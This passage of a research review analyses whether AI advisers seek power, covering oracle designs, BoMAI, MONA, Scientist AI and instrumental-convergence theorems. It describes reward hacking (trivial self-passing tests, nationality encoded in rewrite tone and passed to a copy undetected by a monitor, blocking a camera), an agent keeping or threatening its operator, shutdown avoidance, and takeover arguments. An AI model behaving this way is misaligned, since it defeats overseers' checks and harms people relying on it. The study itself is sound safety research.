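where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the best answer is the oracle's honest expectation. One example is $-(F-o)^2$. The oracle does best by answering $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$, the value it expects if nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers cannot help, because the oracle earns nothing whenever it has readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling. A company's actual profit became 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones. By a calculation not in the paper, its mean squared error on published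 forecasts should settle at about 19, for companies whose profits would have averaged 12.5 without forecasts. An oracle scored on published forecasts could remove this error by choosing forecasts that make themselves true, such as 10.5 for the company in the example. The counterfactual oracle gives up that accuracy but has no incentive to influence anyone.

The design suits forecasts better than plans. To score a forecast of whether a treatment works, people must test the treatment during an erasure. To score a new plan on its results, someone would have to carry it out without anyone having read it. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might forecast a world in which they read the second one's answer.

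Another of their designs, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, applies more directly to advice. It chooses from a short list of answers that people believe are safe. For example, to learn which research project to fund, people could fund both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did. Since people act on the answer, this reward is message value, but over a list that they control. Each reward must cover only one answer, because a series of safe answers could be dangerous in combination. Answers from two oracles could also be dangerous in combination if the second oracle answers before people have scored the first.

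### Ending the episode before the answer leaves the room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives the most complete formal exception to instrumental convergence. Its boxed myopic agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and all its remaining steps earn 0. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit.

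At step j of episode i, the agent maximizes only the reward for the rest of that episode,

$$V=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,k)}\right],$$

where m is the number of steps in an episode. Nothing the agent does can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then all the rewards for the episode are in. Gaining power outside is therefore useless to it. Inside the room, the usual logic still applies. Leaving early is a kind of shutdown that pays the lowest possible reward, so the agent has an incentive to keep the operator there until the episode runs out.

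The design would be enough if the agent understood its situation, but it has to learn a model of the world from experience. Two models could fit that experience equally well. In one, the reward is what the operator enters. In the other, it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone might alter later. An agent that believed the second model might trick the operator into having the memory changed after leaving. Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause.

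To favour benign models, they penalize models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial probability by β, a number between 0 and 1. A benign model can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, which should save memory. The safety result needs two main assumptions:

- *Prior support*: the true environment is among the models that the agent considers, and the true behaviour of a human mentor is among the policies that it considers. (The mentor takes over whole episodes when the agent expects to learn enough from them.)
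- *Space requirements*: any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true one.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer and that no information escapes from the closed room. Theorem 5 then states that

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\Pr\big(\text{from some episode on, the agent's chosen model is always benign}\big)=1.$$

The proof combines three facts. The agent's chosen model eventually becomes accurate about the agent's own behaviour. With a severe enough penalty, the agent very probably eventually chooses only models that use no more memory than the true one. Under the second assumption, any accurate model that uses so little memory is benign. A separate theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, so the design does not make the agent useless.

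The weakest part is the assumption that modelling a room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) support it with results from ten simulated environments, where successful agents for larger environments tended to use wider neural networks. This evidence, which they describe as preliminary, is only loosely related to the assumption. The guarantee also holds only eventually, and nobody could run the algorithm, because it has to simulate the entire world under a vast number of hypotheses.

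The agent could also threaten the operator with harm outside unless it got a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This reply is weaker for an adviser, because people normally ask for a plan intending to act on it.

When operators reward an agent for solutions, it also has an incentive to be convincing, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the next episode to ask for the best case against a proposal, or having two agents debate in the room. Another variant rewards the agent when its text improves the operator's predictions of real events. These changes could make the advice more truthful, but they don't determine what a good plan does once the operator leaves the room with it. If operators reward plans that keep options open, the unambitious agent will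 write such plans.

### Approval in place of outcomes

A sealed room is impractical for most advice, but developers can remove later rewards during training instead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study *reward hacking*, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers would not want. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on

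$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a)=r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can look far ahead but must not base its estimate on what actually happens afterwards. Theorem 3.1 states that such an agent has an incentive to control the current state and the current reward, including the approval, but no later states or rewards. An agent that developers train by ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of them.

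Three experiments compared the methods. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests that its code could pass. Under MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on them using only the rewritten text. In the data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions got much worse when the researchers changed the nationality on each application, while the MONA model's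 performance did not change.

The third used a simulated grid in which an agent could block a camera and then collect a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time, compared with 0% under MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

These results depend on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The model in training learned to pass nationality to this copy without the monitor detecting it, and the hacking returned. Approval had become what this report calls message value, with the copy as the reader.

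Overseers in practice would probably rely on learned judgments, which Heath tested in the camera task. With the best learned overseer, the agent did not hack, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The agent may therefore have learned too little to hack, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

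MONA's main limitation for written advice is that a whole plan can be a single step. It removes the incentive to prepare for later rewards, but it doesn't stop an adviser from misleading the overseer within one text. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than evaluators can judge accurately, which for an adviser means submitting a plan in short stages. An overseer who sees that the room leads to the best outcome will still approve of going right. The method ensures that a plan gains power only in ways that look good to the overseer, but it also loses good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee.

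### Learning from a fixed body of data

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to build an adviser around accuracy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio's team, proposes a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, presents a formal argument for the proposal's safety.

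Bengio and colleagues' predictor learns from a fixed dataset that separates established facts from claims. The dataset records a newspaper sentence X as "this newspaper wrote X", and the predictor has to estimate separately whether X is true. Ideally, the predictor gives the probability that follows by Bayes' rule from the initial assumptions and the data. It may forecast the effects of its own answers, but these effects must never influence which version of the predictor training selects. They call this *consequence-invariant* training.

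One of their examples shows why accuracy alone is not enough. A number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and its probability of moving up equals the published forecast, provided the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer the number towards 5 by forecasting 3/4 whenever it is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

The formal definition of consequence-invariance rules this out. It requires equal treatment of futures that the initial assumptions do not distinguish, including mirror images. A predictor that pushes the number up at 3 must push it down equally at −3, so it cannot steer towards 5 from both. It can still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

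The actual system would also have a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would increase the risk of a specified harm by too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still add more than an acceptable amount of risk. Theorem 5.26 bounds the chance that training produces one:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

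To define $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues group untrained predictors by how well they fit the training objective, and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made them at most a thousand times more common, the chance would be no more than one in a million. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

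The inequality follows in a few lines once such a limit exists, so the safety case depends on both factors being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors must be rare because they have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training directly favours them. This is plausible for harms that need such coordination. But nobody can calculate either factor in practice, and a search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare but not confirm it. The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the data, so it doesn't cover hazards the data don't reveal.

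Readers of a summary of the 2025 paper questioned the distinction between predicting and acting. One pointed out that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone labels its outputs "moves". The reader also argued that several models of the world might fit the data equally well but give different answers, so a very capable system would have some freedom that people could not monitor. A reply suggested treating agency as a matter of degree. It said that training a system on a company's share price over several years would very probably produce a powerful agent, while training it on outputs alone, with no feedback from their effects, would be much less likely to.

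The chess objection applies especially to advice. If someone asks an accurate predictor which first move best serves a goal in the three-outcome example, the true answer is "right" for four of the six versions. Neither honesty nor consequence-invariance changes this count. The 2025 paper warns that people could turn the system into an agent by asking what to do to achieve a goal and feeding back what happens after each action, and the 2026 guarantees do not cover agents built on top of the predictor. The guardrail might block a plan that gains power, but only if its designers included the effects of such plans in their definition of harm.

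### Would the output change if people responded differently?

The chess example suggests that we can't tell from a system's outputs alone whether it is trying to influence anyone. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test. A system counts as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change the policy it chooses. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

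The paper's main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It moves the way it intends with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese 70% of the time, and going left finds it 30% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse will start going left.

For an adviser, there are two separate things to vary: what happens when people carry out a plan, and what people do after reading it. Suppose the best outcome is R2, and a distrustful executor always does the opposite of each recommendation. An adviser that maximizes plan value still writes "go right, then choose R2". One that maximizes message value writes "go left", and once the executor is in the room, it recommends R1. The table applies the test to each objective. (Kenton and colleagues do not discuss these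 cases.)

| What training rewards | Output changes if the plan's steps have different effects | Output changes if people act differently after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plan value | yes | no |
| Message value | yes | yes |
| Approval, with no later reward | only if raters take the effects into account | no |
| Accuracy on answers that nobody reads | if the question concerns those effects | no |
| Accuracy on answers that people act on | if the question concerns those effects | yes, if their actions affect the truth |

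The test has to cover the process that produced the adviser. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat would go on as before if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. A trained policy with fixed weights generally does not adapt either, but retraining in a different environment would produce a different policy. Developers could therefore train two copies of an adviser, each with simulated readers who respond differently from the other's, and compare the plans. A difference would show that training rewards influence over readers. If there is no difference, the plans could still be harmful, because an adviser that maximizes plan value would pass the test and still recommend going right for most goals.

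## Which goals the word "most" counts

Claims about AI systems that act refer to "most goals" because nobody knows which goal a future system will have. Turner and colleagues therefore consider every permutation of a goal and compare how many are best served by each action. An adviser's goal is usually known, because someone states it when they ask for a plan. If a company wants to close, the best plan closes it, even though staying open would better serve most permutations of its goal.

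The count can still matter for advice if the person asking is undecided about their goals, or if it describes the goals of everyone who asks.

### Executors who are undecided

Suppose again that a company can close at once (L), or keep trading and later choose between a sale (R1) and a merger (R2). One of these outcomes would be worth 10 to the company, another 5 and the third 0. The company does not yet know which is which, but it will find out before it has to choose between a sale and a merger. If the six possibilities are equally likely, closing is worth 5 on average and staying open is worth 8.3. Staying open remains the better choice until the probability that closing is best exceeds 60%, if the other possibilities stay equally likely among themselves. (These figures are not from the literature.)

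Here the six versions represent one company's uncertainty about its own goal, so they directly affect what an adviser should recommend, but only through the probabilities the company assigns them. As Thorstad points out in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, a decision-maker's expected reward already includes its uncertainty about its reward, and the decision-maker has no further reason to worry about permutations. Equal weights are right only if the company considers the six versions equally likely.

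Uncertainty about the world can have the same effect as uncertainty about the goal. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) imagine two people going to an airport, only one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. They call this advantage *goal robust* power, because it helps with one fixed goal as circumstances change. An adviser would recommend bringing money for a taxi whether or not it helped with most other goals.

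*Goal agnostic* power, by contrast, is the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and it depends on what an observer believes about those goals. Levinstein and Rushing think people mainly fear a third kind, control over resources that matter to humanity. Nobody has more of that control than the President of the United States, but Levinstein and Rushing expect that many people who would happily take an easy $10 million would avoid the job.

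### Requests as a population

Most people who ask for a plan have at least a rough idea of what they want. For them, "most goals" has to mean most requests, which is a claim about how often people ask for different things. In the three-outcome example, going right is best for most requests if fewer than half of the people who ask want L most. Counting permutations of three different rewards gives a share of one third, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that share among real people.

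The pairing proof shows what would be enough in general. It matches every goal r that favours left with a different goal φr that favours right. Let w(r) be the share of requests that have goal r. The tendency then survives uneven requests if

$$w(\varphi r)\ge w(r)\quad\text{for every goal } r \text{ under which left is strictly better.}$$

This weighted version is not in the 2021 paper. It requires that people make the matching request at least as often as the original one.

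Goals may not be equally common in real populations, and the imbalance could go in either direction. If only one company in twenty wants to close, staying open is best for 95% of them, above the two-thirds from the count. But that is because companies usually want to survive, and the theorem adds nothing to that explanation. Among people settling a dead relative's affairs, almost everyone wants to close the estate, so the best plan usually goes left.

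People also describe their goals by a few features of the world. Suppose a company's owners care only about whether it survives. They would see a sale and a merger as equally good, so only two kinds of goal are possible, one favouring survival and the other favouring closing. Shuffling the rewards would also produce a goal on which closing and selling are good but merging is bad, which nobody who cares only about survival could have. If the two possible goals are equally common, right is best for half of the requests instead of two-thirds.

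The probability that right is best falls gradually as more requests treat R1 and R2 alike. If a share c of requests do so, and rewards are otherwise independent and uniform, that probability is 2/3 − c/6. With nine doors in the room, right would normally be best with probability 9/10, but this falls to 2/3 if people distinguish only two kinds of outcome behind the doors. These calculations are not from the literature either. The size of the tendency thus depends on how many differences between outcomes people care about, which is also why the item-based goals in Montezuma's Revenge lowered the proven factor.

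Deadlines matter because keeping options open often takes time. Theorem 6.13 ranks plans by their long-run average reward, so arriving late does not lower a plan's rank. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources first would only delay the milk. In the three-outcome example, suppose three people each want a different outcome. If they have only one step, going left is best for the person who wants L, and no plan helps the other two. If they have two steps, going right is best for two of the three.

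Many requests also contain constraints. Someone might ask for a way to sell a company without breaking the law. The orbit of that goal gives equal weight to a version that rewards breaking the law without selling the company. Budgets, working hours and legal limits tend to rule out ways of gaining power, and counting permutations doesn't account for how often people impose them. Some constraints work the other way. For example, "Keep us in business whatever happens" rules out L and every other plan that gives up the company's options.

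### When several plans are equally good

In the 2021 definition, an action counts as optimal if at least one optimal policy takes it, so two actions can both be optimal for the same goal. In the three-outcome example, two actions tie in this way under two of the three ways to assign rewards of 1, 1 and 0. In those cases, the theorem does not determine which plan an adviser will recommend. The next table shows two ways to break the ties.

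| Reward at L | Reward at R1 | Reward at R2 | Optimal first moves | Recommendation if shorter plans win ties | Recommendation if plans with more options win ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | left and right | left | right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | left and right | left | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | right | right |

An adviser that prefers shorter plans goes left in two of the three cases, even though the orbit meets the theorem's definition of tending to go right.

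Ties would be rare if everyone gave each outcome its own precise value, but many requests are either met or not, such as a request for a room that holds 80 people on a certain date. Suppose there are nine doors on the right, and five of the ten possible outcomes would satisfy the person who asks. There are 252 ways to choose those five. Going right is optimal in all of them, and going left is also optimal in 126. In those 126 cases, half of the total, the recommendation depends entirely on how the adviser chooses between equally good plans.

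This gives developers an easy safeguard. When several plans satisfy a request equally well, developers can tell the adviser to choose the one that gathers the least or closes off the fewest options for other people. The person who asked loses nothing by their own standard. The safeguard does little for finely graded goals, because an outcome on the right that is even 0.01 better breaks the tie.

### Shutdown, Dreamland and permuted values

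In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad raises three objections to using the 2021 theorems as evidence that AI will disempower humanity. The objections concern agents that act, and limiting the system to giving advice does not affect the strength of all three in the same way.

The first is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering anyone. The argument for catastrophe requires that many intelligent agents would pursue something so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks shutdown avoidance belongs later in that argument, as a reply to the suggestion that people could switch off a system already trying to disempower them. It gives little reason to expect that a system would try.

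This gap is wider for an AI that only gives advice. Its plans protect whoever carries them out from shutdown, so even a strong tendency to avoid shutdown would not make the AI harder to switch off. The people carrying out a plan also have other aims, and most people would refuse to take steps far less extreme than world takeover to complete a restructuring plan.

In the earlier paper, Thorstad draws on the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways people might lose power. They could come under the illegitimate power of AI systems, become unable to build flourishing lives, or lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilization. The third seems most relevant to advice, since people could keep all their formal options while advisers in effect made the decisions. But this would depend on how heavily people relied on advisers, and the theorems have no variable for that.

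Thorstad's second objection replaces the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If defenders of the theorem accept this conclusion, Thorstad argues, designers could remove the danger by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar Dreamland's states are and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but accepting it means giving up the kind of counting by which most goals seemed to favour avoiding shutdown.

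A company's version of Dreamland could offer ten closing dates. If each date is a separate outcome with an independent reward, there are ten ways to close and two ways to stay open, so staying open is best with a probability of only 1/6. But an adviser to a company that wants a merger would still recommend staying open, however many closing dates were added, so the easy fix fails for advice. The other reply becomes easier to defend, because the company can say which outcomes it regards as alike. If it does not care when it closes, the ten dates should count as one. The criticism of the counting method is therefore still valid, and the natural remedy is to count only the differences that matter to the people asking for advice.

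The third objection is that permuted goals are little evidence of how an agent will behave. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2 will shut down. Many permutations of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but it acts on its actual values. The number of such permutations would matter if the agent could easily have had different values, which Thorstad doubts. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options produces many more permutations that favour crime without making crime much more likely.

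This objection is weaker for an adviser in one respect. The same system really does receive permuted goals, because one company wants a merger and the next wants to close. Nobody has to imagine a different training process giving it different values. Counting permutations is a reasonable rough guide where people want very different things, as with mergers, but a poor one where almost everybody agrees, as with robbery.

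### Whether good goals are hard to specify

Turner and colleagues suggest that designers may find it hard to specify a good reward function. Thorstad answers that this claim needs an argument. With an adviser, the person who writes the request does part of the specifying, which can go wrong in at least two ways.

The adviser might misunderstand the request. Suppose, for illustration, that the adviser replaces the true goal with a random one of the six versions 6% of the time. A company that wants to close then receives a plan to stay open 4% of the time, while one that wants a merger receives a plan to close 2% of the time. Random errors would favour staying open by two to one, but actual errors are unlikely to be random. An adviser would more easily confuse a sale with a merger than confuse either with closing, and that mistake does not change the first step.

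The adviser might also fully understand a request that leaves out something important. Thorstad discusses an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of compounds. Thorstad described a similar task to GPT-4o, now an old model, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused, saying this would cause unnecessary harm.

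GPT-4o was giving advice in this test, so the result is more relevant to advisers than to systems that act. But Thorstad proposed the monstrous plan himself and only asked the model to comment on it. A harder test would be to ask a model for its own plan and see whether it includes milder harm, such as taking up laboratory time that other patients need. Even a system that understands what people want may not act accordingly if developers select its plans by a score that leaves those wishes out.

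People at least have a chance to notice an omission when they read the plan. They would reject a plan that infects everybody, but they might accept one that inconveniences people they have never thought about.

### Random desires over contingency plans

Gallow asks what follows from not knowing an agent's desires, without first assuming that agents seek power. The agent's desires assign a number to each *world*, meaning a complete way things could turn out. Gallow treats these numbers as random and assumes that the expected number is the same for every world, that numbers above and below it are equally likely, and that learning the numbers for some worlds reveals nothing about the others.

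Under these conditions, random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two plans over the other (Proposition 3). This holds however much the plans leave to chance, so it also covers a plan that the executor will follow only in part. With three or more plans, tendencies can still appear, for example when there are more plans of one sort than of another. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are five prizes and the agent must take the last one if it gets that far, one plan takes the first prize and four begin by waiting. When all five prizes are equally likely to be best, waiting on the first day is best with probability 4/5. The three-outcome example works the same way, with one plan that goes left and two that go right.

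Gallow considers *resolute* agents, which pick the best contingency plan at the start and stick to it, and *sophisticated* agents, which predict what they will choose later and take that as given. It is debatable which is rational, but an executor who faithfully follows a written contingency plan behaves like a resolute agent. In this respect, Gallow's result fits advice better than many systems that act for themselves.

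Gallow imagines an agent with random desires that can either stop and survive for certain or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin by playing than by stopping, so a resolute agent is much more likely to play. With a limit of two rounds and normally distributed desires, the probability of playing at least once is about 64% (this calculation is not in the paper). Gallow uses the example to show that a preference for having more choices later is not a preference for survival. It also shows why random desires are a bad model of requests, since almost everyone who asks for advice wants to live.

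Random desires also favour plans that leave less to chance. Gallow measures this by

$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that plan A leads to world W. A certain outcome scores 1 and a fair coin toss about 0.71. If desires are normally distributed and there are at least three plans, one with a higher score is more likely to be the best (Proposition 4), even if there is only one plan of each sort. When the executor follows a single crucial step only 70% of the time and otherwise ends up somewhere else, a plan that would have scored 1 scores 0.76. Unreliable executors would therefore tend to make ambitious plans less attractive.

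This result does not carry over to all advice because it assumes that no two plans can lead to the same world. Gallow defends this assumption for agents by counting an agent's choice as part of the world, since the agent may care about what it chooses. But a person who asks for a plan usually does not care which document they received, and their habits may lead to the same outcome whatever it recommended. Gallow also proves that each of n available acts is best with probability at least $1/2^{n-1}$, but this guarantee can fail too. For example, if people can get every outcome for certain, a gamble between outcomes is never strictly best.

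Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve one's present desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping them leaves two possible results and changing them leaves one, so keeping them is best more than half the time. With advice, the desires belong to the executor. An adviser might recommend that a founder write the company's present aims into its constitution so that later directors cannot change them. This would suit a founder with settled aims, but not one who is still deciding what the company is for.

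### Near-absolute power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by Christian Tarsney, makes weaker assumptions about goals: every permutation of a goal is equally likely, no range of goals is impossible, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. A *random agent* has a goal drawn from such a distribution, maximizes expected utility and picks at random when options tie. In the three-outcome example, this agent goes right with probability exactly 2/3 under any such distribution, because it breaks ties at random.

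Tarsney calls an advantage *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as to reject it, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. The paper then compares two options, A and B, by the probability distributions over final outcomes that each would let the agent bring about.

| How A compares with B | How often a random agent chooses A |
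|---|---|
| A allows everything that B does, and more | more often than B |
| Everything B allows lies strictly inside what A allows | with probability 1 |
| A allows a relabelled copy of everything that B does, and more | at least as often as B |
| A relabelled copy of what B allows lies strictly inside what A allows | more often than B |

"Strictly inside" means that A would still allow any slightly different mixture of outcomes. The third row is closest to the 2021 theorems, and Tarsney uses an example to show why it cannot guarantee more. One option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second option contains a relabelled copy of the first plus an extra mixture, but the extra mixture only helps agents who would have chosen that option anyway, so a random agent is equally likely to choose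 either option.

These results assume that whoever has the options will use them well. Suppose a company has already arranged a sale, and a plan would add the possibility of a merger. If the company's managers would follow the adviser's recommendation to sell only 70% of the time, and otherwise choose the merger out of habit, the extra option lowers the chance of a sale from 1 to 0.7. The larger set of options is then worse for every goal that favours the sale. The first two rows of the table are therefore guaranteed to hold only if the people carrying out the plan do so perfectly.

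Even with perfect executors, the better plan depends on the kind of request. Tarsney compares the power to rule out one outcome with the power to make one outcome more likely. With three outcomes, the first power leaves the remaining two equally likely, and the second raises one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. The first is better for a person who would be happy with either of two outcomes, because it guarantees one of them, while the second gives only an 80% chance. If the person would accept only one outcome, the second is better, at 60% instead of 50%. Which plan is better for most people therefore depends on whether most would accept two of the outcomes or only one.

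The distribution over goals stops mattering when power is nearly complete. No position is better for any goal than *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Agents with a realistic chance of gaining near-absolute power would therefore be willing to give up a lot or take large risks for it, unless they already expected to do well without it. Tarsney adds that if AI systems instead operate among many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet life, convergence may be relatively little help in predicting what they will do.

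Nearly everyone who asks for a plan is in that second situation. A shopkeeper has no path to controlling the economy, and an adviser that recommended trying would be giving bad advice. But absolute power is relative to a set of outcomes. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody suffers. When a request concerns only a few minor features of the world, complete control over them may be easy to get and harmless. The result becomes worrying when the request covers things that many other people also want to influence, as when a government asks how to secure its position for the next fifty years.

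Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are even roughly random. The argument about absolute power does not depend on this assumption, so it is more useful for advice than the results that compare probabilities.

### Taking what the request leaves out

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses no distribution over goals. Its model divides the world into separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each, which may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states. It chooses the best complete sequence of actions that its resources allow, so its output is already a written plan. The model has no randomness, so a fixed list of actions is as good as a contingency plan.

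Two definitions lead to the results. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if no change there affects its utility. A *cheap lunch* is a way of acting in a region that returns all the resources it uses at each step and at some point produces more. The three theorems are:

1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves free, then at least one optimal plan extracts new resources from the region.
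2. If those new resources also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region.
3. The same holds when the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region could matter to it.

The first theorem allows a tie, since another optimal plan may leave the region alone, but the second and third theorems do not. In the toy example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent's goal is to have as many ones as possible. It can burn a bit to gain energy and use that energy to change a zero to a one elsewhere. If there are enough zeros in other regions, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in any region to which it is indifferent.

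A school timetable, an example not taken from the paper, shows how this applies to advice. A school asks for as many music lessons a week as possible and doesn't mention sport. Using the sports hall would allow three more lessons, and booking it is free. By the second theorem, every optimal timetable uses the hall for music. If the school had said that sport matters, but never by more than the value of two lessons, the third theorem would give the same result. If sport could matter by as much as four lessons, the third theorem would not apply, and the best timetable would depend on how much sport was lost.

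Thorstad finds these results unsurprising, because everyone already knew that agents who care nothing for people would treat them badly. Thorstad asks why anyone should expect an AI to be so indifferent, when its designers could give a high weight to the region where people live. This criticism is fair when the model is used to argue about AI systems' own goals. It is less convincing for requests, because nobody lists everything that a plan should leave alone. An adviser that scores plans only by what the request mentions is indifferent to almost everything, even if its designers made no unusual mistake.

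The theorems hold if people carry out the plan exactly, because the proofs don't depend on who acts. They are less secure when ordinary people carry it out. A cheap lunch has to return everything it uses, but people cannot recover the hours they spend on a task. If working time counts as a resource, many ways of gathering resources no longer qualify as cheap lunches, although they may still be worth the effort. The people in the other region can also object, negotiate or refuse, and the model covers their reactions only if the agent can predict them perfectly.

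A good adviser might fill the gaps in a request with common sense, as a human timetabler would. Thorstad also suggests simpler protections, such as multiplying an act's value by the probability that people would not judge it morally catastrophic, or ignoring acts for which that probability is too low. These might well stop a plan to strip the Earth of its resources, but they would not save the sports hall, because nobody considers a lost hour of sport a catastrophe. To prevent that loss, the school would have to mention sport in its request or notice that the timetable left it out.

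## Whether the danger lies in successful plans themselves

A person who states an ordinary goal clearly can still get a dangerous plan if nearly every way of achieving that goal is dangerous. Some authors hold that this is true of very hard goals. If they are right, the danger does not depend on who carries out the plan, and it depends much less on how people's goals are distributed.

### A random plan that works

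Rob Bensinger set out the argument in April 2023, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit.) A plan here is any sequence of actions that pushes the world towards a state that is hard to reach. Bensinger imagines drawing one at random from all the plans that anyone could write in a formal language, weighted by length. All we know about it is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as a fast-running software copy of a human brain. Bensinger claims that pressing a button to carry it out would very probably kill everyone, for three reasons:

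1. A goal this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is likelier to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and eliminates potential threats.
3. People's bodies, food, water and air are resources, and people are potential threats, since they could build a rival AI.

To connect the random draw to real systems, Bensinger argues that machine learning is on track to produce systems whose plans are more like random draws than like the plans of brilliant humans. Human plans tend to be safer because human brains share a lot of complicated machinery, which an AI will lack unless someone builds it in.

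Write w(p) for the weight of plan p before anyone knows whether it works, and s(p) for its chance of success. The claim is then that the following probability is close to 1:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{success})=\frac{\sum_{p\ \text{dangerous}}w(p)\,s(p)}{\sum_{p}w(p)\,s(p)}.$$

The first premise shows only that successful plans could do great harm, so the argument depends mostly on the other two. Those premises imply a higher s(p) for dangerous plans, but the weighting counts against such plans. On the usual reading, each extra bit of length halves a plan's weight, and steps that gather resources make a plan longer.

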